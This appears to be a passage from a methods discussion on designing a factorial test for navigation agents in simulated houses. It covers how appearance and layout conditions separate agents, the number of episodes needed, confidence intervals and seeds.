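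A better design drops a factor. With only familiar goals, crossing appearance with layout takes four conditions. Agent A scores 92, 88, 52 and 48%, and Agent B scores 92, 52, 88 and 48%, so the test clearly separates them. With 50 familiar and 50 new houses, and ten episodes per house with each appearance, one policy needs 2,000 episodes, as many as in House3D's test. For success rates near 50% and a within-house correlation of 0.1, the difference between familiar and new layouts then has an interval of about ±8.5 points. That interval is wide, but the test could still detect a 40-point drop. It would also need at least three seeds to check that the result doesn't come from one unusual policy.

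This version can't show whether the agent handles new goals. Testing that requires training agents with and without true labels, then comparing them in new houses on familiar and new goal categories. This design also has four conditions.
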